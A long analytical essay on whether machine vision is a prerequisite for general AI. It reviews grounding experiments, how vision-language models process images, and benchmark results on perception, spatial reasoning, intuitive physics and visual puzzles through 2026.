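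Experiments can test how much a program has learned about things it has never sensed. An early example, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick's *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), tested whether a text-only model's words for directions and colours are related to one another as real directions and colours are. If they are, showing the model what a few of the words refer to should be enough for it to work out the others.

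For directions, they wrote out small grids of zeros with a single 1 in each and told the model the answers, such as "left" when the 1 was on the left. After several examples, they gave it a grid whose answer was a word not used in the examples, such as "right". For colours, they used the three numbers that tell a computer how much red, green and blue light to show. The models ranged from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

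Small models mostly failed, while the largest learned the words in the examples and got several new ones right. The largest model could have memorised colour codes from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole set of colours or directions. This made every memorised pair wrong but kept the relations between the words, and the model still coped. It did much worse when they scrambled the pairs at random, which destroyed those relations. This suggests that text had taught the model how colours relate to each other and how directions do, and that it needed only a few examples to connect the words to something outside the text, much as in Harnad's zebra example.

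GPT-3 is now a very old model, and the test used only a few tidy domains. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covered far more words, about 4,400, which people had rated in two earlier projects with 829 and 3,500 participants. The participants had rated, for example, how pleasant a thing is, how strongly one experiences it by sight or smell, and how much one uses the hands or mouth in dealing with it. Xu and colleagues had language models rate the same words and measured how well their ratings matched the participants' ratings.

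The models matched people best on features unrelated to the senses or movement, such as how emotional a word is. They matched less well on sensory features and least on movement features. Models that had also trained on images matched people more closely on visual features. The images probably contributed to this, since a general improvement in more recent models should have shown up across all features.

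This is the best evidence that text leaves gaps of the kind the grounding argument predicts, but it is less clear that they matter for general intelligence. Xu and colleagues measured resemblance to typical human ratings. People born blind would also differ from those ratings, as they did when they sorted animals by colour, and no one would call them less intelligent for it. The largest gap was in movement, which a camera would not obviously fill, since people learn what kneading dough feels like by doing it.

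*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), by Junlin Han and colleagues at Meta and Oxford, examines the reverse question of how much of a model's ability to *see* comes from text. Engineers usually build a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, in stages. They train a language model on text, attach a separate network that converts images into units the language model can process, and then train the combination on pictures with questions and answers. Because the finished model mixes vision and language so closely, it is hard to tell what each contributed.

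Han and colleagues separated them by varying the text used to train the language model before it was given any images, then testing each finished system on visual tasks. They ran more than 100 experiments on models of five sizes, using 500,000 hours of processor time.

They found two kinds of visual ability with different origins. The ability to reason about what is in a picture came mostly from text that contains a lot of reasoning, such as computer code, mathematics and academic papers, and it kept growing as the amount of such text increased. The ability to perceive what is there came from a broad mix of text and depended more on the image network and the later training on pictures. Text that describes the visible world was crucial, but adding more than a modest amount brought little further benefit. They then used these findings to choose the text for a larger model, trained on a trillion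 tokens.

If reasoning grew out of sight, as the argument from the visual cortex holds, we would expect a system to need visual experience before it could reason well about pictures. These experiments showed nearly the reverse. A model learned to reason from code and mathematics and could then apply that reasoning to images after relatively little training on them, although its perception still depended heavily on images. The experiments tested questions about pictures, which the kind of reasoning learned from text helps to answer, so they provide little evidence about physical tasks such as catching a ball or folding a shirt.

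### Text by people who could see

People who can see wrote nearly all the text in these experiments. When a novelist writes that the moon rose behind the church, the sentence draws on what the novelist has seen, and a model trained on millions of such sentences gets a great deal of visual knowledge second-hand. The model's success, like that of blind people who learn from sighted authors, therefore doesn't show that the same intelligence could have developed in a world without sight.

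A clean test of whether a model relies on what sighted people have written would train it only on text by people blind from birth, but far too little of that text exists. The closest evidence is the finding that models need some text about the visible world, though not much. This suggests that sighted people's descriptions matter for visual tasks, but no one has shown that a model needs them to reason about mathematics or law.

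A machine trained on text borrows from people who have seen the world, but this hardly matters for forecasting whether researchers must get a machine to learn by seeing before it can have general abilities. The text already exists, and any laboratory can use it. The borrowing matters more for whatever nobody has written down. Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu give the examples of how a particular stroller folds and how a rose opens and then collapses over several weeks. To learn such things, a text-trained machine would have to watch, touch or simulate them itself, or ask someone who had.

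### Vision researchers on the route through vision

*Visual General Intelligence*, the source of several points above, is the fullest recent case for starting with vision. It grew out of a workshop at a 2026 computer vision conference. Nearly all of its 21 authors specialize in vision, robotics or image generation, so they have an interest in their field being seen as important. Kataoka and colleagues ask whether training on images and video could lead to general intelligence, as training on text led to broad language abilities. They call this a pathway but don't claim it is the only one, and they acknowledge that GPT-3 acquired its abilities without images, sound or a body.

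The contributors disagree about nearly everything beyond that. Yuki Asano firmly puts vision before language. He thinks a system must first discover which things belong together, which persist when out of sight and how the observer is moving. Language would then be a way to query and instruct a system that already understands the world. He thinks it should learn as a baby does, from a continuous stream without labels or goals. He doubts that a bigger Transformer with current training methods will achieve this, though he adds in footnotes that he would be happy to be wrong and that scaling up video generators is also a reasonable bet.

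Robert Geirhos is much more confident in that bet. He thinks the recipe behind language models, training large generative networks on huge amounts of data, will work for video too. A network that generates a whole scene must get the cow and its shadow right, whereas one that only labels photographs can answer "cow" whenever there is grass. He cites Google's video generator Veo 3, which can do several visual tasks that no one trained it for.

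Wu and Wu object that a convincing video of a falling cup shows that the model has learned what falling cups look like, but not that it represents the cup's weight or the table's friction. They prefer systems that recover such properties explicitly, and suggest that AI agents that are good at programming could do this by describing objects in code and comparing the result with the image. If that works, progress in language and programming would improve vision, the reverse of the order Asano proposes. They caution that today's agents rely on what language models have already learned about everyday objects and perform worse without it.

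Deva Ramanan disagrees with LeCun on method and partly with Asano on the importance of sight. He bets that generative models will make approaches like LeCun's unnecessary, whereas LeCun, in his 2024 slides, advised researchers to abandon generative models. Ramanan also notes that the vast majority of demonstrations of legged robots, including backflips, use no vision. The robots rely on sensors that report the position of their joints, much as people find a key in their pocket by touch. They would still need some way to find the stairs in an unfamiliar building. Ramanan has heard roboticists call vision the least important sense for a robot. He thinks they are wrong, because vision carries more information about the surroundings than any other sense, and he suspects they avoid it partly because simpler signals are easier to work with.

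Liu thinks text-dominated training may miss an important kind of experience, but says he doesn't know whether that is what current AI lacks. He guesses that some forms of visual intelligence might need 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much effective computing and data processing as language models do. People have already invented words to summarise experience, but images have no equivalent units, so a vision system must discover for itself what to keep and what to ignore. David Fouhey is less worried, and rejects the usual complaint that machines learn less efficiently than toddlers, because more problems in vision have turned out to be solvable with enough data than researchers expected.

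If Liu's guess is roughly right, a laboratory that insisted on vision first would take the most expensive route to general AI while a cheaper one was available. That would be worth it only if the cheaper route fell short of general AI, as Asano and LeCun expect it to. Kataoka and colleagues conclude that it may be too early to ask whether vision already offers a path to general intelligence. They think researchers should first establish whether intelligence can emerge from visual experience, and propose looking for abilities that transfer to new tasks, knowledge that the system can revise, and reliable action in unfamiliar places.

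## What vision systems still get wrong

The fourth step of the argument from the visual cortex is that machines don't yet see well. In 2010 that was true for almost any task. As of late 2026, whether it is true depends on the task and on whether the system is allowed to use software tools. Scores change so fast that a year-old result is often out of date.

### How a vision-language model takes in an image

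A language model first turns each token of text into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A vision-language model has to turn a picture into a sequence of vectors of the same kind.

It starts by cutting the image into small squares called patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A 14 × 14 patch has 196 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, making 588 numbers in all.

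An image network called the encoder, usually a Transformer, converts each patch of the image into a vector. Its layers then mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of brown fur also reflects the ear next to it. Many encoders were trained like CLIP, by matching pictures with captions.

Another small network translates the encoder's vectors into ones the language model can process. Some systems merge four neighbouring patches into one unit at this point to reduce computation. The units then go into the same sequence as the words of the user's question. From there, the language model has no access to the pixels unless it can call on other software.

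The encoder is usually a tiny part of the model. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's July 2026 technical description of a large Chinese model, reports that the encoder has 401 million of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, or about one in 7,000. The language model's own layers also process the image units, so this share isn't comparable with vision's 27% of the human cortex. But it shows that engineers have not copied the brain's division of resources.

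### How a small gap disappears

Suppose a user uploads a picture of 2,016 × 2,016 pixels and asks whether the two large black discs in it touch. A white gap, four pixels wide at its narrowest point, separates them. Suppose also that the encoder takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, as many did in 2023 and 2024.

The system first shrinks the picture by a factor of 2,016 / 336 = 6, so each new pixel is the average of a block of 6 × 6 old ones. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a block that contains the whole width of the gap has a brightness of

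4/6 ≈ 0.67,

which is light grey. If the gap falls across two blocks, each has a brightness of 2/6 ≈ 0.33, and the white gap becomes two dark grey pixels between black ones. A person who saw only the shrunken picture might also say that the discs touch.

The encoder then divides the small picture into 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The grey smudge is only one or two pixels wide. The encoder could still preserve it, since the vector for each patch often has more numbers than the patch's 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, but what it preserves depends on its training. A caption would probably read "two black circles" whether or not the circles touched, so training on captions does little to make the encoder record the difference.

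Engineers can keep more detail by not shrinking the picture, but this takes much more computation. At full size the picture has 144 × 144 = 20,736 patches, 36 times the 576 in the shrunken version. A Transformer's attention compares every patch with every other, so the number of comparisons goes up by a factor of 36², or 1,296. Merging the patches in groups of four reduces them to 5,184 units, which is still nine times 576 and means 81 times as many comparisons.

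Cropping takes much less computation. If the system cuts out a square 336 pixels wide around the narrowest point and processes it as a second image, the gap is again four pixels wide and fully white, and this adds only 576 units. But the system has to work out where to crop using only the blurred version.

### From naming objects to finding gaps

By 2015, image networks made fewer errors than a trained human volunteer at naming the objects in ImageNet's photographs. In 2024, Xingyu Fu and colleagues introduced BLINK, a test that turns classic vision problems, such as judging which of two marked points is closer to the camera, into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, got about 51% right, compared with 95.7% for people and 38% for guessing. *Vision language models are blind*, published the same year by Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, reported that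 four leading models averaged about 58% on tasks such as telling whether two circles overlap and counting how often two lines cross.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also found that models did almost perfectly when the shapes were far apart, as one would expect if small gaps get lost. But when the researchers trained a very simple classifier on the encoder's output, it could answer the questions. The encoder had kept enough information, so the language model's failure to use it was also part of the problem.

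Khoja and Hiscott compare that generation of models to a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second. The person has time to recognise a dog on a beach, but not to count the pebbles or imagine the dog from behind. Some older tests hid this weakness because a model could pass them without using the images. One model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images, when researchers removed the images.

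### Fine perception and counting

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed the *BabyVision* test so that knowledge and language would not help. They drew on textbooks and vision tests for children under 12 to write 388 questions of 22 types. They discarded images that contained much text or required cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts independently agreed on the answer. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect three pieces of rubbish to three bins, and the model has to match each piece to its bin.

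Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test, as did 11 leading models and several variants.

| Task | Adults | Best model, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Counting stacked blocks, some hidden | 100% | 20.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Finding the identical picture | 80% | 26.5% (Doubao 1.8) |
| Mazes | 95% | 30.0% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% (Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) |

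Most models did far worse than the best one. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. About a third of the questions were multiple choice with four options each, so guessing alone would have earned about 9%.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. The comparison is rough, because 20 points on a 20-question test is four questions and the children all came from one school population.

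The models' written reasoning suggests what went wrong. In the rubbish puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro described the line from the plastic cup as curving down along the outermost path on the left, then running along the bottom. At one of the crossings it switched to another line, and it matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. In another puzzle, where it had to find the piece that fits a hole, it described one candidate as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow neck, and chose the wrong piece. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models turn shapes into words and lose whatever the words leave out, whereas people compare the shapes directly.

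The pattern of scores fits this explanation fairly well. Models did best where a short rule describes the answer, such as "the brown part moves two places each time", and worst where the exact outline matters. But a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer. Poor perception might cause the vague wording instead of the reverse, since a model that couldn't make out the outline would also describe it vaguely.

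Six months later, Moonshot AI's announcement of its model, *Kimi K3* (2026), reported much higher BabyVision scores for that model and four American ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, Kimi K3 85.7%, GPT-5.5 83.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.2%. The gap between adults and the best model had shrunk from 44 points to fewer than four.

These models could write and run Python programs while they worked, which the adults could not. Chen and colleagues had also published their questions, so later models may have been trained on them or on many similar puzzles. The January scores are therefore out of date, but the July scores don't prove that AI systems now see as well as adults.

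### What code adds

A program can solve a maze without recognising it as one. It sorts the pixels into wall and floor, marks every floor pixel it can reach from the entrance, and traces the path back from the exit. To find the one different picture in a row, it can subtract each picture from the next and look for pixels that don't cancel. A model that uses such programs still has to choose the method and check the result, but the exact comparison no longer depends on its image encoder.

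Moonshot did not publish BabyVision scores without Python, so it is unknown how much code contributed to the scores. For other tests, it published scores both with and without Python. The hardest of these is ZeroBench, a set of 100 questions that Jonathan Roberts and colleagues wrote in early 2025 to be too difficult for any model available at the time. Each question requires several steps, such as counting many small items in a cluttered photograph and then doing arithmetic with the counts. All 20 models that Roberts and colleagues first tested scored zero.

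| Test | Claude Fable 5 alone | With Python | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroBench | 23.0% | 46.0% | 17.0% | 35.0% |
| CharXiv (charts from scientific papers) | 88.9% | 93.5% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| MathVision (mathematics with diagrams) | 94.8% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 97.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 81.2% | 86.5% | 83.0% | 84.6% |

On ZeroBench, code roughly doubled the scores of all five models in Moonshot's comparison. The gains on other benchmarks look small because there was less room for improvement. Python cut Claude Fable 5's error rate on MathVision from 5.2% to 1.4%, a reduction of nearly three quarters, but cut its error rate on ZeroBench by only 30%.

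Models have also improved without using code. *Kimi-K2.5*, which describes Moonshot AI's earlier model, lists ZeroBench scores without tools of 9% for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, 8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 3% for Claude Opus 4.5. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had reached 23%, GPT-5.5 22% and Claude Opus 4.8 17%. Moonshot labelled only the later scores as best of five, meaning a question counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so more generous scoring may explain part of the rise.

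Kimi's encoder hardly grew between K2.5 and K3, from 400 million weights to 401 million, while the whole model grew from about one trillion to 2.8 trillion. Moonshot did revise the encoder's design and may have trained it better, but if the scores did rise, a larger encoder was not the reason. This fits the finding of Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues that the language model failed to use information the encoder had supplied.

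Reading ordinary scientific charts is no longer a good example of something machines can't do. CharXiv, a test of chart reading, is the clearest case of models overtaking people without using tools. When Zirui Wang and colleagues published it in 2024, GPT-4o answered 47% of its reasoning questions correctly and people answered 80.5%. All five models in Moonshot's comparison now match or exceed the human score without running code.

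More specialised charts are still difficult. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI laboratories, runs a test called Chartography, which covers the graphics that professionals use, such as survival curves from medical trials and contour maps. Of the leading models of autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71%, Claude Opus 5.5 66.3% and GPT-6 Sol 53.6%, according to the leaderboard in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. The scores depend on expertise as well as eyesight, because someone who has never learned what a survival curve is could see every line on it and still answer incorrectly.

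Moonshot's PerceptionBench is closer to a pure test of vision, since it covers elementary visual skills and Moonshot lists its scores without Python. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 59.7%, Kimi K3 scored 58.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last with 47.2%. Moonshot has not given a human score, so a score near 60% might mean that the models see poorly or that the questions are very hard. Still, the same models scored over 80% on BabyVision with Python, so vision alone may not explain those higher scores.

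Whether help from code counts as seeing depends on what "prerequisite" means. If it means that a system needs vision to do its work, the scores with tools are the relevant ones, because an office that needs the number of cracks in a photograph of a bridge can use a correct count from a program as well as any other. Scale Labs has built a test around this way of working. It gives models six tools, but the questions include no instruction to use them. The main tool is a Python program that alters an image so that the model can look at it again. Code is much less useful when there is no time to run it, as when a robot has to catch a falling plate.

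### Space and viewpoint

A vision system can recognize every object in a room and still fail to determine what would be on its left if it turned around. Three tests measure this kind of spatial understanding.

SPACE, from researchers at Apple, adapts tests that psychologists use on people and animals. For example, the model has to rotate a shape mentally, or learn the layout of a place from a walk through it and then find a shortcut. MindCube shows the model a scene from a few positions and tests it on things hidden from the current view. VSI-Bench, by Jihan Yang and colleagues, uses videos of someone walking through real rooms. The model has to answer questions such as how many chairs there were, how far the sofa is from the stove, and which way to turn to reach the door.

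| Test | Earlier score | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE (a subset) | 43.8% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 70.8% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 88.9% |
| MindCube | 38.8% (GPT-4o) | 59.7% (GPT-5) | higher than either model |
| VSI-Bench | 45% (Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024) | 67.5% (Cambrian-S, 2025) | 79% |

The SPACE and MindCube scores come from Khoja and Hiscott, and the GPT-5 score on SPACE comes from tests at the Center for AI Safety, where the lead author of their definition of AGI works. In the 15 months between the two models, the SPACE score rose by 27 points, or 1.8 a month, closing 60% of the gap with human performance. At that rate, closing the remaining 18 points would have taken ten more months, until about June 2026. This extrapolation could be wrong, since progress often slows near the top of a scale, but it is reason enough not to treat the 2025 scores as the present limit.

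On VSI-Bench, people answered nearly all the questions about layout and order correctly. They were much less accurate at estimating sizes and distances in metres, where they did only a little better than the best model. The benchmark's average score combines both kinds of question, so it doesn't show this difference.

MindCube trained a small open model to write out a rough map of the scene before answering, and the model's score rose from about 38% to about 60%, roughly level with GPT-5. So part of the weakness was that models didn't combine the views into one layout unless made to.

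A more recent result comes from computer-aided design, where a system has to produce an object with the right three-dimensional shape. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports scores of 96.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 92.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro by 24 October 2026, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The scores are Moonshot's own, and nobody had yet checked them independently. The models also used tools, and design software works out much of the geometry for its user. High scores on this task show that a model can specify a shape accurately, which is a different skill from judging a real room by eye.

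### Physical plausibility in video

By the age of three or four months, babies expect an object to keep existing when something hides it, according to research that Chen and colleagues cite. Psychologists learned this by showing infants possible and impossible events and measuring which they looked at longer.

Meta's IntPhys 2, published in 2025, applies the same idea to machines. It uses computer-generated videos of realistic scenes, some of which break one of four rules: objects persist, they keep their shape and colour, they move along continuous paths, and they don't pass through each other. In an impossible video, a ball might roll behind a box and never come out. The system has to judge whether the events are plausible, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were almost always right, and Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than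 chance.

Vision systems score much higher on ordinary questions about video. On Video-MME, a test of video understanding, Kimi K3 scored 90.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 89.5% in July 2026. But this version of the test included subtitles, and a system can learn a lot about a cookery programme from what the cook says, while the impossible videos have no commentary.

Part of the difficulty may lie in how models receive video. Many receive only a small sample of frames, perhaps one per second, because every frame adds hundreds of units to the sequence. If a ball vanishes in mid-air for half a second, the sample may include no frame from that half second, so the model couldn't notice. Companies could fix this by spending more on computing. The problem would be harder to fix if a model received every frame and still failed to detect anything odd about a ball turning into a cube. We can't use the 2025 scores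 to distinguish between these explanations or to judge how the models of late 2026 would do.

### Veo 3 and seeing by generating video

Some researchers think a vision-language model is the wrong kind of system for such tasks because it has to answer in words. A video generator takes a still image and an instruction, and answers with a few seconds of video that begin with that image. If the image is a maze with a red dot at the entrance, and the instruction is to move the dot to the exit without crossing a wall, the dot's path in the video is the answer.

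Geirhos, who contributed to the white paper on visual general intelligence, tested Google's generator Veo 3 in this way with Thaddäus Wiedemer and other colleagues in 2025. Google built Veo 3 for entertainment, but Kataoka and colleagues list tasks it could do without specific training, including marking the edges in a picture, separating objects from the background, sharpening blurred images and following the connections in a network of dots.

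Wiedemer and colleagues measured some of these abilities. Veo 3 found a valid path through five-by-five mazes within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, its predecessor from about half a year earlier. On a standard scale for edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77, while the best specialised program scored 0.90. That is impressive for a general model that wasn't trained for the task, and so is the improvement over Veo 2 on mazes.

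Ten attempts is a generous allowance, though. A system with only a one-in-seven chance on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in ten with a probability of

1 − (6/7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.79.

A user who doesn't already know the answer also can't tell which of the ten videos to believe.

Chen and colleagues got much worse results from still-image generators. They adapted 280 BabyVision questions so that a system could answer by drawing on the picture. Google's Nano Banana Pro got 18.3% right, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 got 9.8%, and every generator they tested scored zero on mazes and tangled lines. The tests are not directly comparable, since the mazes differed and Chen and colleagues averaged over attempts instead of taking the best of ten. But video generators could plausibly do better because they can advance the dot a little in each frame, much as a language model can work through a problem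 in steps, while an image generator has to produce the whole route in one picture.

Geirhos expects video generators to improve as language models did between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The comparison is fair in one respect, since GPT-2 could also do many tasks to some degree but none reliably. We can't infer from the comparison how long the improvement will take.

### V-JEPA 2 and predicting without pictures

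Meta's V-JEPA 2 also learns from video, but it never generates any. It follows LeCun's proposal to predict summaries of scenes instead.

During training, a program hides large parts of a video. An encoder E converts the visible part x into a set of vectors, and a second network, the predictor P, uses them to predict the vectors of the hidden part y. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, Ē, converts the real hidden part, and training reduces the difference between the two:

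error = | P(E(x)) − Ē(y) |

This formula doesn't refer to pixels, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. But it could also leave out everything by producing the same vectors for every video, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Meta's researchers reduce this risk by updating the copy Ē only gradually, as a running average of the encoder, instead of training it to make the prediction easy.

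In 2025, Mahmoud Assran and colleagues reported that V-JEPA 2, with a small classifier added, identified the action in short clips 77.3% of the time on a test in which motion matters more than objects ("pushing something so that it falls off the table", for instance). They then trained it on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm so that it could learn how the arm's movements change the scene. For each task, the robot received a picture of the goal. The system predicted the summary that each of many possible movements would lead to, chose the movement whose predicted summary was closest to that of the goal picture, and repeated the process after every step. In two laboratories that it had no data from, it picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts.

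This is good evidence that a system can learn something useful about motion from video without labels or language. But the tasks were very simple by human standards, and someone had to photograph the goal in advance.

An earlier version of the system also did well on intuitive physics, at least in simple scenes. Quentin Garrido and colleagues compared its prediction error on pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and took the larger error as a sign of surprise. On the original IntPhys test, the error was larger for the impossible video 98% of the time, while leading vision-language models were close to chance. On the more varied and realistic scenes of IntPhys 2, systems that predict video lost most of this advantage. By 2025, systems trained with LeCun's method had learned some physical regularities but did not apply them reliably in new surroundings.

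### Routine engineering or a breakthrough

Khoja and Hiscott base their case for routine engineering on the rate of improvement, but routine work probably doesn't explain all of their best example, the 27-point gain on SPACE from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Between those releases, OpenAI developed the first reasoning models, which Khoja and Hiscott classify as a breakthrough. Some of the gain probably came from that breakthrough, but it was in reasoning rather than machine vision. If it raised visual scores, that supports their broader claim that better vision can come from progress in other areas.

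The improvement on BabyVision doesn't have this problem. The leading models in the January 2026 table were already reasoning models, and Chen and colleagues ran them at the highest effort available. OpenAI's score still rose from 34.4% for GPT-5.2 to 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol in about half a year. Only GPT-5.6 Sol had access to Python, but connecting a model to a programming language is ordinary engineering.

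Chen and colleagues took a more pessimistic view of their own results, concluding that better basic vision may require new designs or training methods, not just larger models. They tested four sizes of the same open model, Qwen3-VL. The smallest, with 4 billion weights, scored 14.6%, and the largest, with 235 billion, scored 22.2%. That is a gain of 7.6 points for a 59-fold increase in size, or about 4.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching the adult score of 94.1% would take another 17 tenfold increases, which is impossible.

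They were right that size alone would not be enough. But a new training method need not be a breakthrough. The later scores suggest that better training, larger models and tools together made up most of the difference within months, and none of the companies involved announced a new kind of machine vision first.

The case for a breakthrough is stronger for long video. Cambrian-S, a paper whose authors include both LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, trained a fairly small model on 590,000 questions about space and raised its score on VSI-Bench by some 30 points. But the model did badly on recordings of up to several hours, made by joining videos together, in which it had to remember where unusual objects had appeared or keep a running count as the camera moved from room to room. The paper concludes that scale alone will not be sufficient. As a first step towards an alternative, it presents a system that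 predicts what comes next in a video and stores what it failed to predict. This system outperformed the leading commercial models of the time on the long recordings.

Asano's proposal for a system that never stops learning supports the same conclusion. Such a system would have to detect when something new has happened and select which of its parts to change. He expects it to need separate parts for perception, a model of the scene and memory, each learning at its own speed. He suggests that such learning might use energy on the scale of a light bulb rather than a city.

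Many of the gaps that Asano and the Cambrian-S team identify are in memory and continual learning. Khoja and Hiscott also think continual learning requires a breakthrough, but they treat it as a separate ability from vision, so the two sides disagree partly about what counts as vision. If vision means answering correctly about a picture or a short clip, the rates of improvement suggest that routine engineering will be enough, especially for systems that can use tools. If it also includes following a changing world for hours and learning from it, both sides expect to need something new, though that may not come from vision research.

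Results on intuitive physics are harder to interpret. The near-chance scores of 2025 are compatible with LeCun's call for a new method, Geirhos's bet on larger generators, and ordinary progress, because we can't calculate a rate of improvement without at least two measurements on the same test. Most models' results on BabyVision looked almost as discouraging in January 2026, but by July five of those models had passed 80%.

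## How far weak vision limits general ability

A model that misreads a diagram may still reason correctly from its misreading, so poor vision can lower its score on a reasoning test even when its reasoning is sound. Several people have checked for this by giving a model the same problem in words.

### The same puzzle in pictures and in words

Raven's Progressive Matrices are a common type of intelligence test. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, and test-takers must work out the rule and choose the shape that completes the grid. Khoja and Hiscott report that the models of 2025 did worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures. The top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given descriptions in words, which put them above most people.

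This comparison probably goes back to the journalist Maxim Lott, whose website Tracking AI gives language models a 35-question matrix test from Mensa Norway. In his 2024 post *AIs ranked by IQ*, Lott explains that ChatGPT-4 sometimes used correct logic on an image it had misread. He therefore described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw it. ChatGPT-4 then got 13 of the 35 questions right on average, for an estimated IQ of 85. With the pictures, it had done too badly to get a score.

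A blog, Mr Branding (2025), reproduced Tracking AI's results from June 2025, which include both scores for seven models.

| Model | IQ score with words | IQ score with pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 133 | 86 | 47 |
| Gemini Pro | 124 | 96 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 118 | 80 | 38 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 118 | 97 | 21 |
| Grok 3 Think | 111 | 62 | 49 |
| OpenAI o1-pro | 102 | 79 | 23 |
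| GPT-4o | 91 | 63 | 28 |

The average score for people is 100. With words, o3 would have beaten nearly 99% of people, and with pictures about 18%. The differences are slightly above the range Khoja and Hiscott give, so Khoja and Hiscott may have used a later set of results.

However, whoever writes the description solves part of the problem for the model. The phrase "a circle with a dot at the upper left" already divides the picture into two objects and identifies how they relate, which is often half of finding the rule. Lott tried to describe everything, but any description involves choices like these.

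The gap on this test may also have closed. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* puts the vision version of GPT-5.2 Pro at 135, not far behind the text version. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* reports that the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro tied for first place in April 2026 with 145. Both sites take their numbers from Tracking AI, and 145 is the highest score the test awards, so the tie could hide a remaining difference. The puzzles have been online for years, so they may also have been in the models' training data. Even so, the gap from 2025 is no longer good evidence about the best models.

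### Describing first, then reasoning

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model, rather than a person, describe the images in each puzzle. The model described each image without seeing the others, so its descriptions could not give away the rule that linked them. It then tried to solve the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions.

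They used three sets of puzzles. In Mini-ARC, the model has to work out how one small coloured grid turns into another. In Bongard-LOGO, it has to find the concept that some drawings share and others lack. In ACRE, it has to work out which objects make a board light up. Describing first raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. It raised the score of LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE.

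When GPT-4o wrote the ACRE descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, the pair scored 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o working alone from the pictures. GPT-4o's descriptions closed 60.5 points of the 71-point gap between the two models, or 85%, so LLaVA-1.5's weakness on this test was mostly in its vision.

Wang and colleagues concluded from the models' written reasoning that about 80% of failures came from perception errors. Better vision would not necessarily have fixed all of these failures, because the researchers assigned each one to its earliest mistake. A model that misread the picture, and would also have missed the rule, counts only as having misread the picture. Their results on a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles show how much this matters.

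| Outcome | Pictures only | Pictures and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 13 |
| Failed through perception | 39 | 24 |
| Failed through reasoning | 5 | 13 |

The descriptions removed 15 errors of perception, but correct answers rose by only seven and errors of reasoning rose by eight. So GPT-4o solved only about half of the puzzles it no longer misread, and its poor vision had been hiding poor reasoning on the rest. Reasoning models have improved greatly since GPT-4o and would presumably solve more of the puzzles they perceive correctly, but nobody has shown this by repeating the experiment with them.

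### Enlarged puzzles without any pictures

Mini-ARC is a small version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether a system can learn a new rule from a few examples. Khoja and Hiscott cite an engineer who enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic and found that models then failed many of them. They take this as a sign that models struggle to perceive visual data.

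*LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, a December 2024 blog post by the machine-learning researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar under the pseudonym anokas, describes a test with enlarged puzzles. He duplicated every row and column of a puzzle, so that each cell became a block of four. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 39 puzzles at their normal size but only eight of the enlarged ones.

Some of that drop could be chance, because the model doesn't give the same answer every time. The 39 puzzles were the ones it solved again out of 57 that ARC's organisers had recorded as solved, a repeat rate of 68%. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of the 39 on another attempt at normal size, which is still far more than eight.

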